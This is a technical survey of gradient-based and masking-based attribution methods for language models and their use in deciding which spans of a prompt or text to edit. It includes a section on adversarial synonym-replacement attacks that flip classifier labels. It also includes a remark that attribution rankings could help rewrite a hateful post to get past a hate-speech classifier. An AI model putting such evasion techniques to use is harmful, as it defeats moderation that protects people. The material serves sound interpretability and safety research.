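The first-order estimate came within about 5% of real masking and took about a hundredth of the time. Random positions also produced a change, because the model filled any gap to suit the new value. A stricter comparison subtracts that change. On this measure, the estimate achieved 90% of real masking's improvement over random choice, and gradient × input achieved 39%. The estimate and gradient × input differ only in their reference embedding, so the gap between them is unusually direct evidence for using the reference that matches the edit.

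The gradient norm did slightly worse than random choice overall. Ismail and colleagues suggest that this is because the norm ignores whether an amino acid raises or lowers the property. That explains why it did no better than random choice, but not why it did worse. The norm was better than random choice at lowering properties (0.0201 against 0.0125) and worse at raising them (0.0173 against 0.0312). With only 50 proteins, the overall difference may be due to chance.

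Results will probably be worse on prose, for two reasons. This model was trained on masked sequences with noise added to the embeddings, so its response to a mask should be smoother than an ordinary chatbot's. The test also used a small version of the model, with 24 million parameters.

The properties also suit a linear estimate. Aromaticity, for example, is the share of a protein's amino acids that belong to a few particular kinds, and the measure of water repulsion is an average of fixed values, one for each amino acid. Replacing one amino acid therefore changes such a property by about the same amount whatever the rest of the protein contains. In a film review, by contrast, the effect of the word "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

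### MIST and the reasoning of language models

In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao and colleagues tested linear estimates on ordinary language models as part of MIST, a method for shortening a model's written reasoning. MIST scores each reasoning token for necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls when the token's hidden state, the vector inside the model at that token's position, is set to zero. Sufficiency is how much that log-probability rises when the model runs without any reasoning but with the token's hidden state copied into the last position of the prompt.

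Write $x$ for the question, $c$ for the reasoning, $a$ for the answer, $h_i$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at some layer, and $h_{\text{end}}$ for the hidden state at the end of the question when there is no reasoning. The first-order estimates for that layer are

$$\hat\phi_i = \nabla_{h_i} \log p(a \mid x, c) \cdot h_i, \qquad \hat\psi_i = \nabla_{h_{\text{end}}} \log p(a \mid x) \cdot (h_i - h_{\text{end}}).$$

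The necessity estimate $\hat\phi_i$ is gradient × input with a hidden state in place of an embedding. The sufficiency estimate $\hat\psi_i$ has the form of a predicted replacement effect, with the reasoning token's state as the reference. One backward pass with the reasoning gives the necessity estimates for every token at every layer, and a second pass without it gives the sufficiency estimates. MIST then averages over layers, giving more weight to layers that push the model towards the correct answer. It puts both scores on the same scale and combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

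To check the linear approximation, Zhao and colleagues shrank one token's hidden state at one layer by a fraction $\varepsilon$. If the model responded linearly, the log-probability would fall by $\varepsilon\hat\phi_i$. At the median, the actual fall was within about 10% of that prediction.

This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from only eight chains of reasoning about school maths problems, all written by one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers also kept only the quarter of token-and-layer pairs with the largest real effects, so the check couldn't find tokens with large estimates but small effects. A median can also be accurate when most of the estimates are wrong. If the real drops for five tokens were 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the estimates, the median ratio would be exactly 1, although four of the five estimates would be badly wrong.

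Checking an estimate by shrinking a token's hidden state at one layer differs from any edit a person could make to the text. The token's states at earlier layers stay intact, and other tokens' states can still depend on them. Deleting a word removes it from every layer and shifts the words after it. An estimate made at a late layer also approximates less of the network than one made at the token embeddings.

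A second check is closer to the problem of choosing tokens. Zhao and colleagues compared the top-ranked tokens under each estimate with those chosen by actually changing the hidden states, again with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems:

| Share of tokens selected | Necessity overlap | Sufficiency overlap | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

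For necessity, both results are about 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. That is good enough for a shortlist, though 28% of the tokens in the estimated top 30% were not in the actual top 30%. The check didn't cover the top 10%, which is what someone rewriting two of 20 phrases would select.

They also compared necessity and sufficiency rankings on 100 chains of reasoning about harder maths problems and found them almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of −0.07. The overlap between the top 30% of each ranking was 0.28, about what chance would give. Even a perfect estimate of sufficiency would therefore not help predict what happens when a token's state is removed, which is what matters for masking and deletion.

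### Gradient norms on language models

MIST's main rival among gradient-based scores was GoGI, which Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2025) introduced in *Accelerating Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Zhao and colleagues used a simple version that ranks tokens by the L1 norm of the gradient at a single late layer. They shortened a model's reasoning with each method, trained the model further on the shortened text, and then measured its accuracy and the length of its output. The table gives average changes from a model trained on the full reasoning:

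| Test and model | Accuracy, MIST | Accuracy, GoGI | Output saved, MIST | Output saved, GoGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | −2.4 | −11.9 | 21.3% | 8.9% |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | −1.3 | −9.2 | 13.4% | 14.8% |
| MATH-500, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +5.3 | −6.6 | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | +1.2 | −3.8 | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.7 | −1.2 | 11.6% | 6.8% |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B | −2.8 | −6.6 | 20.8% | 3.4% |
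| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.0 | −2.6 | 3.4% | 2.1% |

GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems, and the other two tests cover a wider range of subjects. Zhao and colleagues describe the accuracy changes as percentage points in their discussion but as relative percentages in their table captions. Either way, MIST had better accuracy in all seven rows and saved more output in six.

It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from using a signed product instead of a norm, because MIST also combines many layers and two kinds of score. For Llama on MATH-500, restricting MIST to one layer or weighting all layers equally lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 4.6 percentage points, so the choice of layers could explain much of the five-point gap between MIST and GoGI on that test. The accuracy figures also depend on what each model learned from its shortened examples, and good training examples don't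 have to contain exactly the tokens whose removal would have hurt most.

In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested deletion directly. They had Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini answer questions about documents and summarise news articles. For each sentence of a response, they ranked the source sentences, deleted the top one, three or five, and measured how far the log-probability of the response sentence fell. The gradient baseline scored each source sentence by summing the L1 norms of its gradients.

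The paper's own method beat the gradient norm on both the top-k drop and the datamodeling score. It runs the model repeatedly, each time with a random set of sentences removed, typically about half of them, and fits a linear model to the results, with a penalty that sets the weights of most sentences to zero. Even 32 runs were enough to beat the gradient norm. Leave-one-out would have taken 167 runs on the question-answering articles in one dataset, which averaged 166 sentences.

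In further tests that included Mistral-7B, the L2 norm did slightly worse than the L1 norm, and gradient × input did worse than the gradient norm. Atanasova et al. and Bastings et al. had found the same weakness in BERT, so it isn't confined to older classifiers. The comparison is a little unfair to gradient × input, which estimates the effect of setting embeddings to zero rather than deleting text. The norm may also have benefited from being summed over the tokens in each sentence, since this favours long sentences, and deleting a long sentence usually removes more information.

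The method's success suggests that a linear model can predict the effects of deletions well enough if its weights come from real deletions. In one example, a response about the weather in Antarctica depended mainly on two of 98 sentences, and the effect of removing both was nearly the sum of their separate effects. When a gradient estimate is poor in cases like this, the reason is that the slope at the original text doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing a whole sentence, not that the sentences interact. The linear model was less accurate for individual words, perhaps because words depend on each other more than sentences do.

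In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) repeated the comparison on newer models and got the same result for the gradient norm. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a version of Qwen-7B trained to reason before answering, and removed single tokens as well as sentences. Their method, AT2, learns how much weight to give each attention head by fitting the heads' attention weights to the effects of real removals. AT2 beat the gradient norm throughout, both on the drop from removing the top five parts and on the datamodeling score.

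AT2 needs about 64,000 forward passes to learn its weights, which makes sense for someone analysing many texts with one model but not for an office with one email. After that, scoring a text took less than half as long as a forward pass and about an eighth as long as a backward pass. These timings imply that a backward pass took about four times as long as a forward pass, although judging by operation counts, the two should take about the same time without the weight gradients. If the gradient does take as long as five forward passes, testing all 20 phrases in the dentist's email takes only about four times as long as computing the gradient.

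Shortcuts to leave-one-out lose accuracy too: in *AttriBoT*, Liu and colleagues found that smaller substitute models gave less faithful scores.

### Ordering words for replacement

A gradient norm should be most useful when the editor will replace words but hasn't yet chosen the replacements. Yoo, Morris and colleagues tested this on BERT and an LSTM in *Searching for a Search Method* (2020). Their program went through a text in order of word importance, replacing each word with the synonym that most reduced the probability of the correct label. It stopped when the predicted label changed or no words were left.

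They tried 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of synonyms. The table gives the percentage of texts whose label changed, averaged over all 15 and for three individual cases. Those three used BERT and synonyms from HowNet, a database of word meanings:

| Order of replacement | Average of 15 | Yelp reviews | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.8 | 72.3 | 48.8 | 82.6 |
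| Gradient norm | 55.2 | 77.6 | 56.6 | 68.4 |
| Effect of deleting the word | 57.5 | 91.9 | 53.6 | 84.8 |
| Effect of an unknown-word token | 57.9 | 92.3 | 53.6 | 85.1 |

On average, deletion did slightly better than a random order, and the norm's advantage was less than half as large. The norm did better than deletion on the film reviews but much worse than the random order on the sentence pairs. With the other two sources of synonyms, the four orders were always within four points of each other.

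The success rate is a poor measure of ranking quality here, because the program eventually tries to replace every word. The order probably matters mainly because the edited text must stay similar to the original, and replacing unimportant words first uses up the permitted change. The norm did need fewer model runs than deletion. On the Yelp reviews in the table, a successful attack took 189 runs on average with the norm and 364 with deletion, which runs the model once for each word before the first replacement.

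Yoo and colleagues conclude that deleting words or replacing them with unknown-word tokens is an excellent substitute for using gradients when an attacker can't see inside the model. For an editor with full access to a classifier of this size, their results also favour measuring the effects of these edits over estimating them from gradients, unless the texts are long or the number of runs is very limited.

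### Whether real masking is a fair standard

All these comparisons use the measured effect of a removal as the ground truth. But the remaining text may be unlike anything in the model's training data, so the measured effect may not reflect how much the removed words matter in ordinary text. If a gradient estimate differs from the measured effect, it has still failed to predict what masking does to the model's output.

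Hase and colleagues object to unfamiliar masks both in explanations and in the tests of explanations, which commonly delete words or replace them with a fixed value. They argue that the altered texts should resemble the training data in both cases.

An editor can use a simpler standard, the effect of the edit they plan to make. If they plan to delete a sentence, the measured effect of deleting it is correct by definition, even if the remaining text is unusual input for the model. Deletion and masking are only substitutes for testing the actual edit when the editor plans to rewrite the sentence instead.

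By that standard, some experiments are more relevant to editing than others. Deleting a few sentences from a news article usually leaves a readable article, so the top-k results in *ContextCite* apply directly to cutting a prompt. The datamodeling score requires deleting half the sentences, which leaves a much stranger text. Yoo and colleagues judge each ranking by replacing words with synonyms, which keeps the text fairly natural. MIST's check of the linear approximation is the least relevant, because a shrunken hidden state may not correspond to any text.

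Unusual inputs can also favour one method over another. ContextCite and AT2 learn from the same kind of removal used to test them. If some of the measured drop comes from the model's reaction to gaps, these methods can learn to predict that part, while a gradient computed on the intact text contains no information about it. Their advantage over gradients might therefore be smaller if the test replaced sentences with neutral ones of the same length.

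### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties, and ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorems to apply.

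A single gradient isn't covered, because it is linear but not complete. In the example of the two free offers, the estimates for the two phrases added up to 0.015, while masking both lowered the score by 0.998. But it is easy to show that a single gradient has a similar limitation. Let $g$ be the slope at the original text and $\Delta$ any number at all, and suppose the score changes along the path to the mask as

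$$f(\alpha) = f(0) + g\alpha + (\Delta - g)\alpha^2.$$

This curve starts with slope $g$ and has changed by exactly $\Delta$ when it reaches the mask. A gradient of −0.85 is therefore compatible with a real masking effect of −5, 0 or +5. Without a limit on the curvature, the gradient at the original text does not constrain the size or sign of the masking effect.

Both arguments concern what is possible for some model, not what is typical of trained models. They are consistent with the results from the protein model, where the curvature was evidently small enough for the estimate to work. But they mean that good results on one model can't guarantee good results on another, so anyone relying on the estimate needs evidence from their own model and kind of edit.

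Bilodeau and colleagues also point out that once a user has a concrete question, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than many attribution methods that are more complex.

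## Correcting the estimate and checking the selected spans

Extra computation can make the linear estimate more reliable. One option is to replace the slope at the original text with one that reflects larger changes. Another is to keep the original slope but use it only to choose which spans to test by actually masking them. Several well-known corrections estimate something other than the effect of masking one span, so it is worth checking what each one computes before using it.

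### Averaging gradients along a path

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Its example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although setting the input to 0 would lower the output by 1. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 0.5, by the distance of 2 and gets the correct change.

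In a text, all the tokens under study move towards the reference together. If $g_t(\alpha)$ is the gradient at token $t$ when every one of them is a fraction $\alpha$ of the way there, the token's score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (e_t - r) \cdot \int_0^1 g_t(\alpha)\, d\alpha.$$

A positive score means the token supports the target, so the sign is the opposite of the predicted masking effect. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues put the number of points at 20 to 300, and each point requires a forward and a backward pass.

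For the email with two redundant free offers, the average slope along the path is 0.166, compared with 0.0025 at the original text. Each offer therefore receives 0.166 × 3 = 0.499. The two scores add up to 0.998, which is the real drop from masking both. But masking one offer lowers the score by only 0.047, so 0.499 is more than ten times too large as an estimate of that edit. Integrated gradients divide up the effect of masking everything at once and don't estimate the effect of masking a single span.

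Answering a different question can still lead to a better edit. Both offers now rank far above "act now", which has a fixed effect of 0.03, so an office willing to change two phrases would pick the right two.

Phrases that depend on each other can cause the opposite problem. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. In their example the inputs are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero. The first input is smaller all along the path, so it gets the entire score of 1 and the second gets 0. Yet setting either input to zero would lower the output by 1. If these inputs were phrases, an editor who couldn't change the first would wrongly conclude that changing the second was useless.

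Moving only one span along the path would give that span's exact leave-one-out effect, but this takes many forward and backward passes, when a single forward pass on the masked text would give the same result.

Checking the adding-up property takes little compute and tests whether the program used enough points. In the example of the two offers, gradients at the midpoints of five equal steps give a total of 0.940, and ten steps give 0.983.

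Much of the case for integrated gradients rests on axioms, such as that scores must add up to the total change in the model's output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four corrected versions. This has limited importance for an editor because none of these axioms requires a span's score to equal the effect of masking that span.

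Researchers disagree about how well the method works on language models. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues tried a version with a zero reference. It gave far too much weight to tokens early in the text, which hid the decisive word, "Columbia". Gradients were very large near the zero end of the path, so the part least like real text dominated the average. They conclude that the method performs poorly on large language models, but a worked example is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion. In steering experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, averaging over just five steps beat ordinary gradients. Using a mask embedding that the model saw in training as the reference, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, should reduce the problem, because at least the reference end of the path would then resemble the model's training inputs.

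*DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients concentrated on a few openly toxic keywords in HateXplain, a collection of posts for detecting hate speech, and tended to miss words that mattered only in context. Replacing the top-ranked tokens with whitespace still caused large drops in accuracy. But someone using the rankings to rewrite a post so that it gets past a hate-speech classifier might remove the slurs and miss the insinuations.

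Another option is to average gradients over random noise. A program adds a small random vector to each embedding, computes the gradient with a forward and a backward pass, and repeats this perhaps 20 times. Averaging smooths out small fluctuations in the gradient near the original text, but it does little about saturation, because the noisy copies stay in the flat region. In the two-offer example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each value raises the estimate for one offer only from 0.0074 to about 0.0095. The program has to average the signed gradients, because averaging their absolute values would lose the sign and stop opposite fluctuations from cancelling.

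### Changing the backward rules

Path averaging repeats the ordinary backward pass many times, while layer-wise relevance propagation changes the pass. It sends the target score back through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, using rules meant to keep the total constant.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use these rules to improve attribution patching, the method that predicts the effect of replacing a model's internal activations. In practice, RelP runs backpropagation with some parts of the network held constant:

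- For normalisation, it holds the scaling factor constant, so the slope no longer vanishes in the direction that only changes a vector's length.
- Common activation functions multiply their input by a factor that depends on that input. RelP holds the factor constant, which amounts to replacing the derivative with the slope of a straight line from zero to the current value.
- Where a model multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, RelP halves the slope of each, so that it doesn't count the product twice.

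The last rule shows why no fixed rule can suit every edit. Suppose the two quantities are 2 and 3, so their product is 6. Removing a phrase that controls both lowers the product by 6. The ordinary gradient estimates a drop of 12, so halving it gives the correct answer. Removing a phrase that controls only the 3 also lowers the product by 6, but in this case the ordinary gradient is correct and halving it gives 3.

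Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real replacement on 100 pairs of prompts. In each prompt, two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and the model has to name the recipient. The second prompt swaps the two names. The table shows the correlation between estimated and real effects for four of the eight models. The residual stream is the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. An MLP is the part of a layer that processes each position separately.

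| Model | Residual stream: plain gradient | Residual stream: RelP | Attention: plain gradient | Attention: RelP | MLP: plain gradient | MLP: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

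RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models, sometimes by a very large margin. Its gains were usually small for attention, where these experiments used no special rule. AtP* corrects for attention directly by recalculating the attention weights. RelP's weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on models many times larger.

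The experiment replaced internal activations, so it doesn't show how well RelP predicts the effect of masking words. The residual stream is the closest of the three kinds of activation to a token embedding, and the gains were consistent there. Ali and colleagues had earlier held the attention weights and the normalisation factor constant, and they also got better word rankings on texts.

RelP adds negligible computation to attribution patching. Both take two forward passes and one backward pass, because the replacement values come from a run on the second prompt. Estimating the effect of masking a token takes only one forward and one backward pass, because the embedding table supplies the replacement. In a separate test on a small model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP identified the features behind subject–verb agreement about as faithfully as integrated gradients with ten steps.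 Most of the extra work in using RelP is choosing suitable rules for each kind of model.

Sundararajan and colleagues object on principle to relevance propagation because its modified slopes can give the same input different scores in two networks that compute the same function with different internal operations. The chain rule prevents this with ordinary gradients. The objection is correct, but an editor works with one particular network and can test whether the scores predict the effects of masking. If they do, it hardly matters that a differently built network would have given different scores.

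### DeltaTrace: slopes from two runs

RelP's straight line for an activation function starts at zero, wherever masking would really move the value. DeltaTrace instead runs the model on the masked text too and uses the values it finds there. For an operation whose input goes from $a_0$ in the masked run to $a_1$ in the original, with outputs $h_0$ and $h_1$, it replaces the derivative with the secant slope

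$$\frac{h_1 - h_0}{a_1 - a_0}.$$

Using the secant slope instead of the local gradient largely deals with saturated attention. In the earlier example, a weight falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the difference between two attention scores changes by 9.2. The linear estimate of that fall was only 0.09. The secant slope is 0.98/9.2, or about 0.107, which gives the full fall of 0.98.

Products need one more rule because both factors can change. DeltaTrace multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor over the two runs. If masking lowers an attention weight from 0.9 to 0.1 and the value it multiplies from 10 to 2, the product falls by 8.8, from 9 to 0.2. The change in the value accounts for 0.5 × 8 = 4 of that drop, and the change in the weight accounts for the other 6 × 0.8 = 4.8. Ordinary gradients would predict a drop of 0.9 × 8 + 10 × 0.8 = 15.2.

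One backward pass combines these slopes, and each token's score is the dot product of its final slope with the change in its embedding. The whole calculation takes two forward passes and this backward pass. It gives each of the two free offers 0.499, as integrated gradients does, but without the many steps. It also shares that method's limitation of dividing up a joint effect. An editor can reduce this problem by choosing only the spans that might be edited and leaving the rest of the text intact in both runs.

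Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. They masked the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps, replacing them with an end-of-text token, and measured how quickly the log-probability of the model's full response fell. These are the areas under the resulting curves for five of the tasks, where lower is better:

| Task | Masking tokens separately | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
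|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.133 | 0.155 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.249 | 0.286 | 0.128 | 0.070 |
| MATH (maths problems) | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.349 | 0.232 |
| Finding eight values of one key | 0.351 | 0.285 | 0.183 | 0.116 |
| Finding the values of eight keys | 0.499 | 0.377 | 0.352 | 0.429 |

AttnLRP is a form of relevance propagation with special rules for attention. FlashTrace, from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), scores whole stretches of a response together and can trace their sources back through the model's written reasoning. DeltaTrace had the lowest area on 10 of the 13 tasks, and FlashTrace on the other three.

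The comparison didn't include plain gradients, gradient × input or integrated gradients. The results therefore don't show how much DeltaTrace improves on the one-gradient estimate, or whether it beats integrated gradients, an older method with the same purpose.

Surprisingly, DeltaTrace also beat masking tokens separately on all 13 tasks. Separate masking can score worse on such a test when several passages contain the same information. But the test also suits DeltaTrace unusually well, because it ends by masking every token under study with the end-of-text token, and DeltaTrace starts from that same comparison.

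A second test avoids this advantage by checking whether the top-ranked tokens include the evidence needed for the answer. On tasks that require following a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 87.8% of the relevant tokens on average, compared with 79.0% for AttnLRP and 76.6% for FlashTrace. On HotpotQA, AttnLRP found all the supporting facts in 42 of 48 examples and DeltaTrace in 41.

### Estimating higher-order terms

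Integrated gradients and DeltaTrace divide up a joint effect. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues still aim to predict every leave-one-out effect, and add the curvature that a single gradient omits.

One method gives each token or passage a switch $w_i$ that gradually blocks attention to it, from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). The target score then has a Taylor series in the switches. One backward pass gives the first-order term for every switch, but computing the second-order term for each of $n$ switches separately would take about $n$ more passes, which would save no computation over actually removing each token or passage.

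Random directions get round this. Suppose there are two switches and the matrix of second-order coefficients is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal of $T$ contains the curvature for each switch alone, −2 and 0, and the off-diagonal entries contain the interaction. Moving both switches in the direction $g = (1, 1)$ changes the gradient by $Tg = (-1, 1)$, and multiplying this entry by entry with $g$ gives (−1, 1). The direction $g = (1, -1)$ gives $Tg = (-3, 1)$, which becomes (−3, −1) after the same multiplication. The interactions cancel when the two results are averaged, leaving exactly the diagonal, (−2, 0). With many switches the cancellation is only approximate, so the method averages over several random directions. It uses random complex numbers instead of signs so that the same calculation can also estimate the third-order and later terms.

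For the two free offers, masking one offer lowers the score by 0.047. The estimated drop is 0.007 with one term, 0.019 with two, 0.030 with three and 0.038 with four. Adding a few terms can also make an estimate worse, as Zhang and Wang found when they added a second-order correction on Pythia-410M.

The guarantee depends on an assumption called stability. Write $T^{(r)}$ for all the coefficients of order $r$, and $\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert$ for the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires

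$$\lVert T^{(r)} \rVert \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

for every positive $B$ and every order $r$, where $\alpha$ is a function that limits how strongly the model can react. Roughly, the higher-order effects have to shrink very fast, and their total size must not grow with the length of the text. If so, the method estimates all the leave-one-out effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with high probability, using a number of model calls on the order of

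$$\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

Past a certain length, the number of calls no longer depends on the number of tokens. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kinds of calls can do better by more than a constant factor.

That constant matters for short texts. With the values in the proof, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/16 requires about 360 exact tests in addition to the random directions, more than testing every token of the dentist's 200-token email would require. A call that computes higher derivatives also takes more computation than an ordinary forward pass.

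Liaw and colleagues ran a very small experiment in which Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered a question about a ceramic coating after reading 12 short passages. They ranked the passages by gradient, removed the top one for an exact measurement, and sketched the other 11 with eight random directions per trial. Over 128 trials, the estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method, and the coefficients shrank over the four orders measured. These results are consistent with stability but can't establish it for other texts or models. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that testing all 12 passages directly may be faster.

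### Shortlisting by gradient and testing by masking

Their first step, a gradient ranking followed by an exact test of the top passage, is useful without any sketching. For a long prompt with 200 spans, testing every span takes 200 forward passes. Computing one gradient takes about as much compute as three passes, though the figure varies with the hardware and software. Masking the 20 highest-ranked spans one at a time adds 20 passes, for a total of about 23. Even if the gradient took as much compute as five passes, the total would be only 25.

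With this procedure, the gradient estimates can be much less accurate. An important span has to rank among the first 20, but its position within them doesn't matter, and the exact tests correct any wrong signs. If signed estimates have proved unreliable on the model, an editor can fill half of the shortlist from the signed ranking and half from the ranking by gradient norm.

The exact tests can expose false alarms on the shortlist, but not important spans that the shortlist omitted. Testing a few random spans from outside the shortlist can give some idea of what it missed. However, if nine of the 180 untested spans are important, a random sample of 20 will contain none of them about a third of the time, so finding none is only weak evidence that the shortlist is complete.

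Redundant spans are the worst case. The linear estimate for each of the two free offers was 0.007, so 20 phrases with estimates of 0.01 would fill the shortlist and neither offer would be tested exactly. Even testing all 200 spans one at a time would show a drop of only 0.047 for each offer.

Masking groups of spans can expose the pair. Dividing the text into 20 groups of ten takes 20 passes, and masking a group that contains both offers lowers the score by 0.998. But random groups of that size would put them together less than 5% of the time. Masking a random half of the text removes both about a quarter of the time, so 11 random halves have about a 95% chance of removing both at least once. Each of those tests also removes about a hundred other spans, though, and leaves a very strange text. Grouping spans by subject makes more sense where possible. A reader can see that both phrases in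 the email offer free whitening, and testing them together takes one forward pass.

When a group matters, the editor should mask all of it and then restore one member at a time, because masking the members one at a time would hide the redundancy again. Restoring either offer raises the score from 0 to 0.95, so each is enough on its own to produce a high score, and both have to be removed to bring it to 0.

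### Exact tests and models without gradients

Skipping the gradient is simplest for a short list of instructions. *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models* (Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, 2026) combines removing and adding text to make prompts safer. Its contrastive target score is the average log-probability per token of a reply that follows the rules minus that of a reply that breaks them.

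The method removes each sentence from the full prompt in turn and marks it for deletion if the score rises by more than 0.2. It also adds candidate instructions, one at a time, to a minimal version of the prompt and keeps those that raise the score by more than 0.15. It then scores the edited prompt and reverts to the original unless the total gain is at least 0.1. This last step rejects combinations of edits that looked good separately but don't work together.

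In one example, a user asks Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to confirm the last four digits of a client's social security number. Removing the sentence that conveyed urgency helped most, and removing the one that protected personal information did the most harm. A sentence about conflicting instructions was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful when added alone. A gradient at the full prompt could not have shown that the sentence's effect depended on the rest of the text in this way.

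The repaired prompt raised the score by 14.41. If the score were an average per token, that rise would multiply the odds in favour of the safe reply by about 1.8 million at every token. This seems implausible, so the figure may be a total over the reply. The score rose in all five safety scenarios, each tested with five reworded requests. But Tang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for each request, so these results don't show that one repaired prompt works for new requests. The main results also use the same score that the edits were meant to raise, and a higher score doesn't guarantee that the model writes safe replies.

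The removal tests take about 26 forward passes for a dozen sentences and two reference replies. A gradient approximation could save some of those passes, but an editor gains little from it on a text this short.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that exact tests need no gradients. They therefore also work through a company's API if it returns log-probabilities. If the API returns only text, two replies to the same prompt may differ by chance, so comparing one reply before an edit with one after it is a weak test of the edit's effect.

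*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) measures how much a token matters by sampling many replies. The method swaps the token for one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, samples replies to the original and altered prompts, and converts them into vectors that represent their meaning. The token matters if the replies to the altered prompt differ from the original replies by more than the original replies differ from each other. In one example, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the person's name, which should have been irrelevant.

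Swapping each token for its nearest neighbours and measuring how much the replies change gives a result closer to a gradient norm than to a masking effect, because it has no sign and measures sensitivity to a small change in wording. If the nearest neighbour of "free" is "complimentary", the replies may hardly change, although deleting the offer would change them completely. The method also needs a lot of sampling, since testing three neighbours for each of 200 tokens, with ten replies per neighbour, takes 6,000 replies.

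A developer who already has a few candidate edits can run the same comparison on them directly. Sampling 20 replies from the original prompt and 20 from each of three rewrites takes only 80 replies and measures the effect of the actual rewrites.
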